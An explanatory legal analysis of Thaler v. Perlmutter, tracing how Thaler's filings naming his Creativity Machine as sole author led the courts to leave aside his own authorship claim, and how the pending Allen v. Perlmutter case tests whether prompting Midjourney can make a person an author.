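# How Judge Beryl Howell limited Thaler v. Perlmutter to a work made by AI alone

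## What Thaler told the Copyright Office

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is a United States copyright case about an image generated by an AI system. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, built the system and calls it the Creativity Machine. In 2018 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register one of its images, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and named the machine as the author. The Office refused because it registers only works with a human author (the human authorship requirement). Thaler sued Shira Perlmutter, then the head of the Office, and in 2023 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal. In court Thaler had also said that he "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work", which might have made him the author. Howell declined to consider this because he had told the Office something different. On a form, he had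 described the image as "Created autonomously by machine", and his lawyer stood by that description in two letters.

### Registration and review

In the United States, copyright arises as soon as an author fixes an original work in a tangible form. Registration with the Copyright Office is voluntary and matters mainly because an American author generally has to register before suing an infringer. Howell explained that a certificate only confirms a copyright that already existed. If the Office correctly refuses to register a work because copyright doesn't cover it, then nobody ever owned a copyright in it.

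An applicant whose claim the Copyright Office refuses can request reconsideration twice. The first request goes to the Office's Registration Program. The second goes to the Review Board, which makes the Office's final decision. The Board consists of the Register of Copyrights (the head of the Office) and the General Counsel, or people they designate, plus a third member whom the Register appoints. Sandra Aistars's *Paradise Rejected* (2022) quotes the regulation for the second request, under which the applicant must address the reasons for the earlier refusal and may add "any supplementary information", and the Board decides on the written submissions.

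The applicant can go to court only then, under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal courts review agencies. The court decides whether the agency's decision was arbitrary or contrary to law, without starting over on the facts. Under the record rule, it normally looks only at the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The agency has to defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time. An applicant who wants a judge to weigh a fact therefore has to present it to the Office first, and Thaler had three chances to do so, in the application and in each of the two requests.

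### The application

The *Appellant's Appendix*, a volume of documents that Thaler's lawyers Ryan Abbott and Timothy Lamoureux filed for the later appeal, contains the application, both requests and all three refusals. Abbott, who is also a law professor at the University of Surrey, certified the application on 3 November 2018. Its main entries were these:

- Author: Creativity Machine
- Author created: "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine"
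- Work made for hire: yes
- Copyright claimant: Steven Thaler (the first name is a misspelling)
- Transfer statement: "Ownership of the machine"
- Year of completion: 2012, with first publication on 25 May 2016

In a separate note to the Office, Thaler repeated that a computer algorithm had created the artwork autonomously and asked to register it "as a work-for-hire to the owner of the Creativity Machine".

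The form combined two theories of ownership. A work made for hire belongs from the start to the employer or commissioning party, whom the statute treats as the author. On that theory, the form should have named Thaler or his company as the author, and no transfer would have been necessary. The transfer statement instead suggests that the machine was the author and that its copyright passed to Thaler because he owned the machine. Neither theory depends on anything Thaler did while the machine was making the picture.

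The form also did not describe how the picture was made. According to Aistars, the picture belongs to a series of images that the machine generated, and described in words, during a simulated near-death experience that was part of Thaler's research on artificial neural networks. An applicant who wanted to be seen as the artist might have explained what he fed into the network or why he kept this picture and not another. Thaler may have made such choices, but he did not tell the Office about any.

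The appeals court later misdated Thaler's application, though the error did not affect the case. Judge Patricia Millett wrote in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that Thaler applied on 19 May 2019, and Courthouse News repeated the month. The form lists that day as the "Registration Decision Date". The application date is 3 November 2018, and Abbott's certification, on the page Millett cites, is also dated 3 November. The Review Board used November, as did IPWatchdog's *Thaler Loses AI-Authorship Fight at U.S. Copyright Office* (2022). May is odd even as a decision date, because the Office sent its refusal letter in August.

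### Two requests, three refusals

The Copyright Office first refused the application on 12 August 2019, in a letter of little more than a page. In the opening sentence, the examiner gave the ground as a lack of human authorship, and quoted the form's phrase about autonomous creation as evidence. The examiner then cited Supreme Court decisions of 1879 and 1884 for the rule that copyright protects the fruits of intellectual labor and the author's own conceptions, and added that the time or effort that goes into a work does not count.

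Abbott's reply is dated 8 September 2019 at the top and 23 September at the signature. He agreed that the submission "lacks traditional human authorship" and that an AI had generated it autonomously, but he disputed the rule that an author must be human. He argued that no statute explicitly requires an author to be a natural person, and that companies already count as authors of works made for hire. He also argued that the old cases came from a time when no machine could automate creativity, so passing remarks in them could not settle the matter. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyright to promote progress, and Abbott thought copyright in machine-made works would do this by making creative AI more valuable to the people who build and own it.

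Frank Muller, an attorney-advisor at the Office, answered on 30 March 2020. He quoted the concession back to Abbott and added a point that the first refusal had not made, that Thaler had not shown any "sufficient creative input or intervention by a human author". The Office's practice manual, the *Compendium*, rules out works from a machine that runs automatically without such input, so the obvious way around the refusal was to offer evidence of human input. Abbott offered none in his second request, of 27 May 2020, which repeats the first letter almost word for word, with the same concession on its first page.

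In both letters, Abbott wrote that "Stephen Thaler was also the AI's user and programmer." Howell would later describe human involvement as "entirely absent" from the record, and this sentence is the closest thing in the record to evidence against that description. But it appears under the heading "Ownership", in a passage about who should hold the copyright if the Office agreed that there was one. Abbott wrote that the machine could not hold it, because machines cannot own property. He preferred the machine's owner, with its user or programmer as other candidates. Thaler was all three, so nobody else had a competing claim. Abbott did not explain what Thaler had programmed for this picture, what instructions he gave, or how any of it showed in the result. A person can program a machine and switch it on but still leave everything expressive to it, which is roughly what Abbott had conceded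 on the first page.

The word "traditional" is a little more ambiguous, since a generous reader could take it to allow for some untraditional kind of human authorship, but Abbott's usage elsewhere gives this reading little support. His letters cite the United Kingdom's copyright statute, which defines a computer-generated work as one with no human author and then treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as its author. The Artificial Inventor Project, the campaign that Abbott leads, describes these as works "lacking a traditional human author". "Traditional" seems to distinguish a real author from a person whom the law merely deems to be one. In the letters, Abbott also asked the Office to list the AI as the author, not to deem Thaler the author.

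The Review Board did not rule until 14 February 2022. It accepted Thaler's account of the facts, as the Office generally does with applicants' statements, but worded it more strongly than he had, saying the AI had created the work "without any creative contribution from a human actor". Thaler's complaint to the court that June repeated this wording without objection. The Board said that to win, Thaler had to either "provide evidence that the Work is the product of human authorship" or persuade the Office to abandon a century of case law, and he had done neither.

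The Board began its legal analysis with *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 decision in which the Supreme Court protected a photograph because it represented the photographer's own conception. It also cited appeals-court rulings against a monkey that had taken photographs and on a book that its publishers credited to spirits, for which the court required human selection and arrangement. The Board rejected Abbott's constitutional argument because Congress need not protect everything that the Constitution allows it to protect. It rejected his argument from works made for hire for two reasons. Such a work requires an employment contract or a written agreement, and a machine can enter into neither. The doctrine also determines only who owns a protected work, not whether the work qualifies for protection. Aistars, who discussed the case in public with Abbott a month later, agreed with the Board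 that this argument depended on whether a machine could be an author.

The Board expressly left open when a person's involvement in a machine-generated work would be enough to satisfy the statute. It noted in its third footnote that it did not need to decide this because Thaler had not raised human involvement "as a basis for registration". The footnote quotes a test from the Register's annual report for 1965: whether the computer is "merely being an assisting instrument" or itself conceives and executes the traditional elements of authorship. The Board did not apply the test to Thaler's work because the account it had accepted included no human contribution. The Office has since issued guidance on AI-assisted works, which a person makes using AI with some creative contribution of their own.

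### Why the form named the machine

Abbott presented the picture this way as part of a project he described to the US Senate as including pro bono test cases that seek rights in AI output "in the absence of a traditional human inventor or author" (Abbott, 2023). Two patent filings that his team announced in August 2019 likewise listed an AI as the inventor and its owner as the applicant (Abbott, 2019). The Artificial Inventor Project points out that in most countries copyright arises without any registry, so the team at first sought copyright registration only in the United States.

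A test case on whether a machine's own work can be copyrighted needs a work that a machine produced with no human creative contribution. If Thaler had claimed even a modest creative role, the Office might have registered the picture because of that role, or refused because the role was too small. Either way, nobody would have had to decide whether a machine's own work qualifies.

Abbott also argued in his letters that a rule refusing applicants who disclose an AI's authorship, while registering those who don't, "encourages applicants to act dishonestly". Anyone in control of an AI can register its output by listing themselves as the author, and the Office has no way to detect this. It knew about the Creativity Machine only because the applicant had disclosed it. According to the complaint, if Thaler had listed his company as the author, the Office would have registered the image and no one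 would have known where it came from.

Abbott also wrote that "taking credit for an AI's work would not be unfair to a machine," but that it would diminish people who create without one. He included the same passage in a comment to the US Patent and Trademark Office, so it was a settled position rather than one devised for Thaler. The Artificial Inventor Project also argues for labeling AI output as such because doing so provides clear title.

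The Board answered the honesty argument in its second footnote, noting that a knowingly false statement in an application is a crime, that the Register can cancel an invalid registration, and that "[a]pplicants who mislead the Office do so at their peril". This covers punishment, but Abbott's complaint was about detection. The writer David Newhoff addresses detection more directly in a reply to Abbott that Aistars published with her own account. He argues that the main use of a registration is to sue on it, and that a lawsuit brings discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, so a false claim of authorship would risk exposure just when it became valuable. But he concedes that this protects only a defendant who can afford to fight, and that for many people a registration and a threatening letter from a large company would be enough to make them back down. Abbott therefore seems to have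 had a fair point about detection, though it concerns how to enforce the human authorship requirement and gives little reason to think the statute lacks one.

Abbott argued that it is dishonest to put one's own name to a picture that a machine made alone. That would apply to Thaler too, unless he had contributed something creative himself. Abbott's letters did not claim that Thaler had, although a lawyer may argue in the alternative. Abbott did so on ownership, where he offered the user and the programmer as fallbacks to the owner. On authorship, he asked the Office to list the machine and offered no alternative.

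## How the claim was lost on appeal

After Howell upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, Thaler appealed to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which reviews the decisions of Howell's court. Abbott and Lamoureux's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2024) devotes about two of its 58 pages, at the very end, to the argument that Thaler himself was the author. The brief presents a single issue, whether Howell was wrong to hold that works created by an AI system cannot have copyright. It presents no issue about the facts she had refused to consider.

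### What the brief argued

Thaler's lawyers spent most of the brief arguing that the machine was the author and that the copyright belonged to Thaler. One basis for his ownership was accession, the property rule under which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. Another was first possession, under which whoever first takes hold of an unowned thing becomes its owner. If the court would not accept a machine as an author, the lawyers argued, Thaler was the author because he was in effect the machine's employer. They cited the extent of his control over the system and *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision on who counts as an employee in copyright law.

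The lawyers argued direct authorship last, as an alternative to all of these. They wrote that Thaler had created and used the machine, which made him the "ultimate originator" of a picture that would not exist without him. They said he had set out to have the work made and was the only person who had contributed to it even indirectly, for example by training the system. The one precedent they cited for this was the passage in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the photograph case, where the Supreme Court describes an author as an originator. They also cited a law review article that traces "author" to the Latin *auctor*, an originator or promoter.

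*Sarony* supports this argument less than the definition suggests. The Supreme Court protected the photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted. The brief lists no such choices for "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". It shows that Thaler was a cause of the picture, but a camera's maker is also a cause of every photograph taken with it. Thaler had a stronger claim than a camera maker because he both built and ran the system, but the brief does not describe what running it involved.

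Other parts of the brief weakened the argument further. In the section on work made for hire, the lawyers wrote that the AI "performed the traditional elements of authorship". They said that Thaler directed it as an employer directs an employee, and denied ever having argued that he directed it in the way a person uses Photoshop. They also accepted that treating him as the author might mean "expanding the meaning of authorship", which they thought much better than leaving AI output without copyright.

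### Part IV of the opinion

A three-judge panel heard the case on 19 September 2024 and ruled on 18 March 2025. Millett, writing for the court, held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The government had argued that the Constitution requires one too, but she left that undecided.

Part IV of the appeals court's opinion deals with Thaler's two fallback arguments. The court rejected on its merits the work-made-for-hire argument, which Thaler had made to the Copyright Office, because that doctrine also covers only "works of authorship" and the court had just held that authorship means human authorship. It did not consider his argument that he was the author because he made and used the machine. The court wrote that Howell had held that Thaler gave up any such argument before the Office, and that his opening brief did not challenge that finding beyond one sentence calling her conclusion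 "based on a misunderstanding of the record below". Quoting its 2014 decision in *Abdullah v. Obama*, the court held that a "bare and conclusory assertion" does not preserve an argument for appeal.

On page 43 of the appeal brief, Thaler's lawyers said there had been a misunderstanding, and they spent the next two paragraphs on what the Copyright Office had known. They quoted the line from the reconsideration letters that Thaler was "the AI's user and programmer" and argued that the Office had therefore always known the machine was acting at his direction. They wrote that "autonomous" only means that a machine can do something that would otherwise take thought.

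But those two paragraphs don't help Thaler much. In one, the lawyers wrote that Thaler was listed in the application as "creator of the Creativity Machine", but the word in his note to the Office is "owner". The line about the user and programmer concerned ownership. In the same paragraphs, the lawyers conceded that Thaler had not made the kind of contribution that traditionally makes a person an author. They cited no law on when an applicant loses an argument by not raising it with an agency, and they didn't argue that a court may hear a new theory anyway. Millett could have acknowledged the two paragraphs and still reached the same conclusion.

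She also cites the wrong pages of the brief for the authorship argument. The pages she cites, 42 to 51, are mostly about accession and first possession, while the direct claim is on pages 56 to 58. The mistake probably made no difference, because those later pages don't contest Howell's ruling either.

Thaler also filed a reply brief, but Millett refers only to the opening one. Appeals courts generally hold an appellant to the opening brief because the other side has no chance to answer a point first raised in a reply. The appeals court was reviewing Howell's decision without deference to her, but this did not help Thaler, because even then a court normally considers only the objections the appellant has argued.

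### Three different rules

Three rules applied to Thaler's claim, and they exclude different things, so saying only that he "waived" it is incomplete.

- The record rule excludes facts that the Office never had, such as any instructions Thaler gave the machine.
- The rule that a party must raise its arguments with the agency excludes theories, including ones that need no new facts.
- The rule about preserving an argument on appeal excludes neither in itself. It leaves a lower court's ruling in place, right or wrong, when the appellant has not properly contested it.

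Howell applied the record rule, writing that Thaler's effort "to update and modify the facts" had come too late. She didn't use the word "waiver" in her opinion. Millett described this ruling as a finding that Thaler had given up an argument, then decided the appeal on the ground that he hadn't challenged that finding. In her introduction, Millett also stated as fact that the argument "was waived before the agency". She didn't examine in Part IV whether he had waived it, although she said in her account of the history that Thaler first claimed in the district court to have directed the machine.

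The difference matters for one version of Thaler's claim. If he meant that he gave the machine instructions for this particular picture, that is a new fact, and the record rule excludes it. But he could have made a purely legal argument that a person who programs and uses a machine is the author of whatever it makes, even when it works autonomously. The facts for that argument were already in the letters, so the record rule does not exclude it. Only the rule that arguments must first be raised with the agency would, and Howell did not clearly apply that rule. She came close when she wrote that Thaler had based his claim before the Office only on owning the machine. The Review Board had come closer in its footnote on human involvement.

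Abbott and Lamoureux could have told the appeals court that Howell had excluded facts but not arguments, and that the court could decide the legal version of the claim on the facts the Office had accepted. They didn't make this argument in the brief, though it would have been a real challenge to any finding of waiver.

Even if it had been preserved, the argument that Thaler himself was the author probably would not have won the case. The government could have pointed to the two letters, which never proposed him as the author. Even if a court had excused that omission, Thaler had described the picture as lacking traditional human authorship. The Board had also given no reasons about his own role for a court to review, so the most he could realistically have expected was a return to the Copyright Office for a new decision. Still, the D.C. Circuit ruled only that his brief had failed to preserve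 the argument, which is much narrower than ruling that the argument was wrong.

### Rehearing and the Supreme Court

On 2 May 2025, Thaler asked both the three judges and the full court to rehear the case. The court refused both requests ten days later. The order on rehearing by the full court records that no judge had asked for a vote on that request.

Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed on 9 October 2025, asked the Supreme Court to consider whether copyright can cover works that an AI system outputs without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" by a person. That wording allows for an indirect or untraditional contribution, but the petition does not argue on that basis that Thaler was himself the author. It argues that he owns the work through work made for hire and accession, has no section on direct authorship, and does not contest the waiver ruling.

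Abbott had a tactical reason to leave the claim out. The Supreme Court prefers cases that raise a legal question cleanly, and his main argument for review was that this one had no factual disputes. The petition said Thaler had "specifically disclaimed a traditional authorial contribution". A serious argument about what Thaler himself contributed would have weakened Abbott's argument for review.

The petition comes closest to arguing authorship when it compares running an AI to taking photographs. Abbott wrote that if Thaler took photographs at random all day, he would be the author of every one, so it makes no sense to treat him differently for running an AI all day. The comparison has some force, since copyright protects lucky photographs. But the cases Abbott cites rely on the photographer's choice of moment, subject or angle, however slight, and the petition identifies no such choice by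 Thaler.

The government at first waived its right to respond, but the Supreme Court then asked for a response, according to a letter from the Department of Justice (2025). The Court rarely takes a case without hearing from the other side, so the request suggests that at least one justice wanted a closer look. In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026), Sauer, Shumate and colleagues replaced Abbott's question with a narrower one about "an image for which no human author had been identified". Patently-O's *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (2026) called this a strategic reframing that tied the case to its unusual facts and left the harder questions about people working with AI for later cases. The government's lawyers also distinguished between the two lower-court rulings, describing Howell as rejecting new facts that contradicted the record and using the word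 "waiver" only when discussing the D.C. Circuit.

Abbott tried to revive the authorship claim in his last filing. The government had argued that Thaler told the Office there was no human creative contribution. Abbott answered in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that those were the Office's words, and that Thaler had disclaimed only "traditional human authorship". The phrase did come from the Office, though Thaler's own complaint had repeated it. Abbott also argued that the justices could consider the authorship claim because Thaler had consistently claimed authorship through his "non-traditional and indirect creative contributions", both in his requests to the Office and in court.

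That is hard to reconcile with the two letters. Abbott cited the part of Millett's opinion that recounts the history of the case, where she says that Thaler first claimed in the district court to have directed the machine. The reply also says that no procedural hurdle stood in the way of the question presented. That was a fair description of the question about machine authorship, but not of the claim that Thaler was the author, which the D.C. Circuit had refused to consider. The reply does not mention that refusal.

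The Supreme Court denied the petition on 2 March 2026. Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case, and the Court turns most petitions down, normally without giving reasons. The justices may think the decision correct, find the facts awkward, or want other appeals courts to consider the question first, so a denial is not a ruling on whether the decision below was right. The government had urged the Court to wait for other appeals courts, arguing that no two of them disagreed. The denial ended Thaler's case and left the D.C. Circuit's opinion binding on the federal trial court in Washington, but appeals courts elsewhere remain free to disagree with it.

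### What Thaler said afterwards

Nine days later the law firm Mayer Brown added comments from Thaler to its note on the denial, *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026). According to the note, he told the firm's lawyers that he had neither prompted the system nor altered the image it produced.

This is a secondhand and incomplete report of a conversation. Thaler may still have trained the network with some result in mind, or picked this image out of many. The report may also be consistent with his statement to Howell that he "provided instructions", if he meant the program itself. But prompting and editing are the first things a person would cite to claim authorship of an AI-generated picture, and he said he had done neither. His account fits the original application much better than what he told Howell. The procedural rules may therefore have hurt his case less than it seems.

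Thaler could in principle file a new application that names him as the author. Neither court forbade this. Both ruled on the application he had made, and a new one would have its own record. The Artificial Inventor Project's page on the case lists a pending application in India, but no new American one that names Thaler as the author. The Copyright Office would no doubt ask why he was now describing the picture differently, and it might argue that the earlier judgment had already settled the matter.

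He might also be able to bypass the Office. Sauer and colleagues note that a copyright owner can sue an infringer even after the Office has refused registration. The court in that lawsuit would not be reviewing the Office's decision, so the record rule would not exclude his evidence. He would still have to show what he contributed to this picture, and his opponent could quote the application, the two letters and his comments to Mayer Brown.

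## What was left undecided for works made with AI

If Thaler ever sued as the author, he would have to show that he had contributed enough to the work, but Howell did not say how much would be enough. Near the end of her opinion, she wrote that artists were putting "AI in their toolbox" and that this would raise hard questions. She asked how much human input makes the user of an AI system an author, how far protection of the resulting image extends, how courts should judge originality when the system may have learned from unknown earlier works, and how copyright might best encourage creative work that involves AI. She answered none of these questions, writing that Thaler's case was "not nearly so complex". She had limited the case to a record in which no human had contributed anything, so she did not need to answer them to decide it.

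### Clues in Howell's opinion

Howell came closest to stating a test when she discussed *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, a case about a photograph. She wrote that the key to that decision was human involvement in the work and "ultimate creative control" over it. On her reading, the photographer had formed a "mental conception" of the picture before the camera captured it.

The part about conception helps people who write prompts, since they may picture a scene, describe it, and reject results until one matches. The part about control is harder for them to meet. Sarony arranged the sitter and the draperies himself, while a prompt that asks for an opera scene leaves most of the faces, poses and lighting to the system. "Ultimate" is also ambiguous, because someone who can reject every result decides which image to keep but may have little control over how any of them looks.

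The phrase is Howell's, not the Supreme Court's. The Copyright Office had used it five months earlier in guidance on registering AI-generated material, which said that people who write prompts lack such control. *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office's brief in a later case, quotes that guidance. If Howell meant the phrase as the Office did, it counts against copyright in works made by prompting. But she was describing a carefully posed studio portrait and did not discuss snapshots, whose makers control far less.

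Howell's account of *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, a 1997 case about a book credited to celestial beings, is more encouraging for people who use AI. The appeals court found human creativity because a group of people "chose and formulated the specific questions asked" and then selected and arranged the answers. Someone who types prompts and picks among the results does something similar, and Howell doesn't suggest that the questioners controlled the answers.

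But the court called the book only "at least partially" a product of human creativity, and the people had put many answers in order. Someone who picks one image out of hundreds hasn't arranged anything. Howell also cited a 1941 case, *Oliver v. St. Germain Foundation*, that shows how little a copyright of this kind may cover. The plaintiff said that a spirit named Phylos the Thibetan had dictated letters to him. He sued a defendant who had copied the spirit's messages, but he did not allege that his style or arrangement had been copied, and he lost. By analogy, an artist might own the arrangement of a series of AI images and still be unable to stop someone from copying one of them.

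*Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), which Howell also cited, is less helpful to people who claim copyright in works they made by prompting. An artist had planned the layout of plants in a wildflower garden, but the court held that the garden owed its form to the forces of nature. A prompt is arguably like the planting plan. Howell used these cases to show that a human must contribute something creative. She didn't need to decide how much, so lawyers on both sides can quote her opinion, but it doesn't settle that question.

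### What the appeals court added

Millett went a little further when she answered Thaler's argument that the human authorship requirement would leave works made with AI unprotected. She wrote that the rule requires only that the author be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Under that rule, using AI does not disqualify a work. The sentence alone could be read to make Thaler the author, since he did all three, but Millett was explaining who can be an author, not what that person has to do. A few pages later, the court declined to consider Thaler's claim that he was the author.

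Millett acknowledged that people disagreed about when a work made with AI can be copyrighted. She cited the Copyright Office's refusal to register the AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and a complaint from the Motion Picture Association that a broad definition of generative AI could cover tools its members already use. She wrote that these disagreements were "neither here nor there" because Thaler had listed a machine as the sole author.

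One of Howell's historical sources may matter more in later cases. To show what "author" meant when Congress passed the Copyright Act in 1976, she quoted a commission that Congress had created to study new technology. The commission saw "no reasonable basis" for thinking that a computer contributes any authorship. It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, which does only what a person directs "in the way it is directed to perform". An artist could argue that if the machine contributes no authorship, all of it must be the user's. But the commission had in mind a machine that follows directions exactly, and the Copyright Office objects to prompts mainly because image generators don't follow them exactly.

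In response to Howell's question about incentives, Millett wrote that machines do not respond to incentives and that the human authorship rule still rewards people who make works with AI's help. She wrote that any further policy argument should be made to Congress.

### The Copyright Office's answer

The Copyright Office gave its view in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), the Office thought existing law was adequate. It concluded that artists do not lose copyright by using AI as an assisting tool, that purely AI-generated material is not protected, and that protection for anything in between depends on the facts.

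The Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone are not enough to make a user the author of the output, because they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so describing a picture is not the same as making one. The output is also unpredictable, so the person who wrote the description does not control how the system turns it into a picture. The Office's earlier guidance gives the example of a request for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style. The user will get a recognizable poem on that subject, but the system will determine the rhymes, words and structure.

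The Office does accept other human contributions. People can claim copyright in their own expression that remains perceptible in the output, in their creative selection or arrangement of the material, and in their creative changes to it. For example, Kristina Kashtanova made the pictures in the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* with the image generator Midjourney, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office registered the text, and the selection and arrangement of pictures and text on the pages, but not the pictures themselves. It added that edits to individual pictures could qualify. The Office also answers Howell's question about scope by limiting the copyright to the human part of the work.

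A May 2026 lawsuit, *Suryast v. Perlmutter*, concerns perceptible human expression. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had AI software render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the result. According to IP & Media Law Updates, Sahni may have stronger facts than an artist who starts from text, because his own photograph is visible in the image. But the photograph has its own copyright, and Sahni still has to show that he authored something new. Choosing a famous painter's style looks more like an idea than expression.

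The same article reports the criticism that the Office promises case-by-case review but in practice refuses anything whose expressive elements involve AI. The Office's registration figures are evidence against the broadest version of that criticism. It had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and its 2026 brief says it has registered thousands of works created using AI. But the Office says these registrations cover what people added, so they don't show that prompting alone has ever been enough to register a work.

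### Jason Allen's application

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal district court in Colorado, raises a question that Thaler's case did not, which is whether a person can hold copyright in a work made with AI. Jason Allen made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with Midjourney, and it won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). He sued in September 2024, after the Office had refused him registration three times. Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter* (2024), carries an April 2025 report that he had hired the lawyer behind the challenge to the human authorship requirement, a reference to Abbott.

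Allen's administrative record is nearly the reverse of Thaler's. Allen named himself as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office learned about Midjourney from national press coverage and asked him how he had made the picture.

Allen answered that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned a grid of four images each time. He picked one, had Midjourney produce four variations on it, and accepted one of the results. He then enlarged it, corrected flaws in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another AI program. The Office therefore had an account of a person's choices, which it never had from Thaler. It ruled on whether those choices amounted to authorship, so Allen does not need to ask the court to consider a new theory.

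But he refused to show the Office his prompts, because that could be like "explaining a magic trick", and described only their general types, such as subject, genre, tone, color, composition and style. His court papers are more specific. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), an article for Law.com, they describe prompts for women in Victorian dresses performing opera, a space helmet for each performer, an audience, and a window onto the world outside. If the Office never had those details, the court could exclude them under the record rule, just as Howell excluded Thaler's "instructions".

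### The arguments over prompts

In August 2025 Allen asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he relied on *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, the 1991 Supreme Court decision that even slight creativity is enough for copyright. He argued that more than 600 rounds of prompting toward a picture he had in mind easily met that standard, and that nobody could call a prize-winning image "garden variety". He also argued that the Office's 1965 test, based on the "traditional elements of authorship", has no basis in the statute, and that the Office was using it to police how artists work.

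The government answered in January 2026 that it had asked whose creativity the image showed and had never called the image uncreative. A prize does not settle whose creativity it was. *Feist* also held that effort alone earns no copyright, so the number 624 proves little. The U.S. Copyright Office compared Allen to a collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), an appeals court refused to treat a woman as an author of software when she had told the programmers what it should do but had written none of it.

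The comparison with a commission is imperfect because a painter who takes a commission is the author of the painting, and Midjourney cannot be an author. On the government's view, the image therefore has no author. This is not a legal mistake, since copyright law leaves many things unowned, though it may seem odd for a picture that somebody worked hard to get.

The government used Midjourney's own manual as evidence about control, citing the line "anything you leave out will be randomized". In one example in the record, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and the color of the owl's eyes. In another, a request for a white bunny with "low ears" produced several with high ears. These examples show that a short prompt determines very little of the image, but they are weaker evidence about a long prompt revised hundreds of times. Allen could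 have supplied better evidence by handing over his final prompt, so the weakness of the government's examples doesn't help him much.

The brief also claims that Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again, and that nothing in the record shows that his first 623 prompts affected the last one. That is slightly overstated, because the brief also describes the variations feature, which made new images resembling the one Allen had chosen. At least one of his choices therefore carried forward, but according to the brief, the feature did not let him say what should change.

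### Cameras and luck

Allen's best argument is the comparison with photography, which Abbott also made for Thaler. *Artist Seeking Copyright Of AI Image Equates Use To Cameras* (Weld, 2025) reports that Allen asked for the same treatment as people who use cameras and cellphones. His lawyers wrote that courts have never refused photographers copyright for lacking "sufficient control". They also cited *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), in which the judges suggested that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accident as their own.

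The government agreed that a machine may do the physical work and that randomness does not by itself rule out copyright. But it replied that photographers own only what comes from their own decisions. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter, the court held that the copyright did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The engraver's slip was still the work of the engraver's own hand. Allen concedes in his motion that picking up a shell on a beach may not give a person ownership of that individual shell.

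The government has the stronger legal argument here, though by less than the brief suggests. Thaler's petition identified nothing like a photographer's choice of moment or angle, and it is hard to name an equivalent in Allen's image without knowing what he typed. If his prompts specified the helmets, the window and each figure's position, those features would at least have come from him, and the court would have to decide whether they are ideas or expression. *Sarony* doesn't settle that question, because the photographer in that case arranged real objects.

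Neither side's argument depends on Howell's question about unknown training material. Allen noted that the Office never accused him of copying an earlier work, and the government mentioned training data only as another source of expression that wasn't his. The problem remains because an original work must be the author's independent creation, and a user who doesn't know what a system was trained on can't be sure that its output meets that condition. The Office also requires applicants to exclude earlier material from their claims, which they can't do if they are unable to identify it.

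### The offer Allen refused

The examiner told Allen that his edits had added "new creative authorship" and that the Office would consider registering the work if he limited his claim to them. He could have done so with a brief statement excluding the AI-generated material, but he declined. The Office imposes the same requirement on applicants whose works don't involve AI, such as someone who adds illustrations to a novel that is out of copyright.

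The government says that Allen's motion hardly discusses the disclaimer requirement, and it asks the court to treat that as a concession. It argues that the refusal was correct if the image contains more than a trivial amount of material that he did not author. But the court would still have to decide authorship, because Allen had something to disclaim only if the Midjourney image was not his, which is the point in dispute. The registration he was offered would also have covered only his corrections, not the composition, the figures or the lighting, which are what people would want to copy.

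### What a ruling could settle

Allen filed his last brief on 27 February 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project. In May, IP & Media Law Updates expected the ruling to be the first to directly address how much human creative direction is enough. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending, and Romano Law still treated it as undecided in July. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

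A ruling in Allen's case may be narrower than either side would like. Judge William J. Martinez is reviewing an agency decision, as Howell was. He decides for himself what the statute means, but the government argues that he must defer to the Office on how Midjourney works and on how settled law applies to Allen's facts. He could uphold the refusal as reasonable on this record, which lacks the prompts, without deciding whether Allen would have won with a fuller one. The government also says that if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for another decision, not order the Office to register the image.

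The technology has also changed since Allen made his picture in 2022. In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office says the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Someone who tells such a system to move one figure to the left and darken the sky, and gets only those changes, has a better claim to have controlled the image than Allen had.
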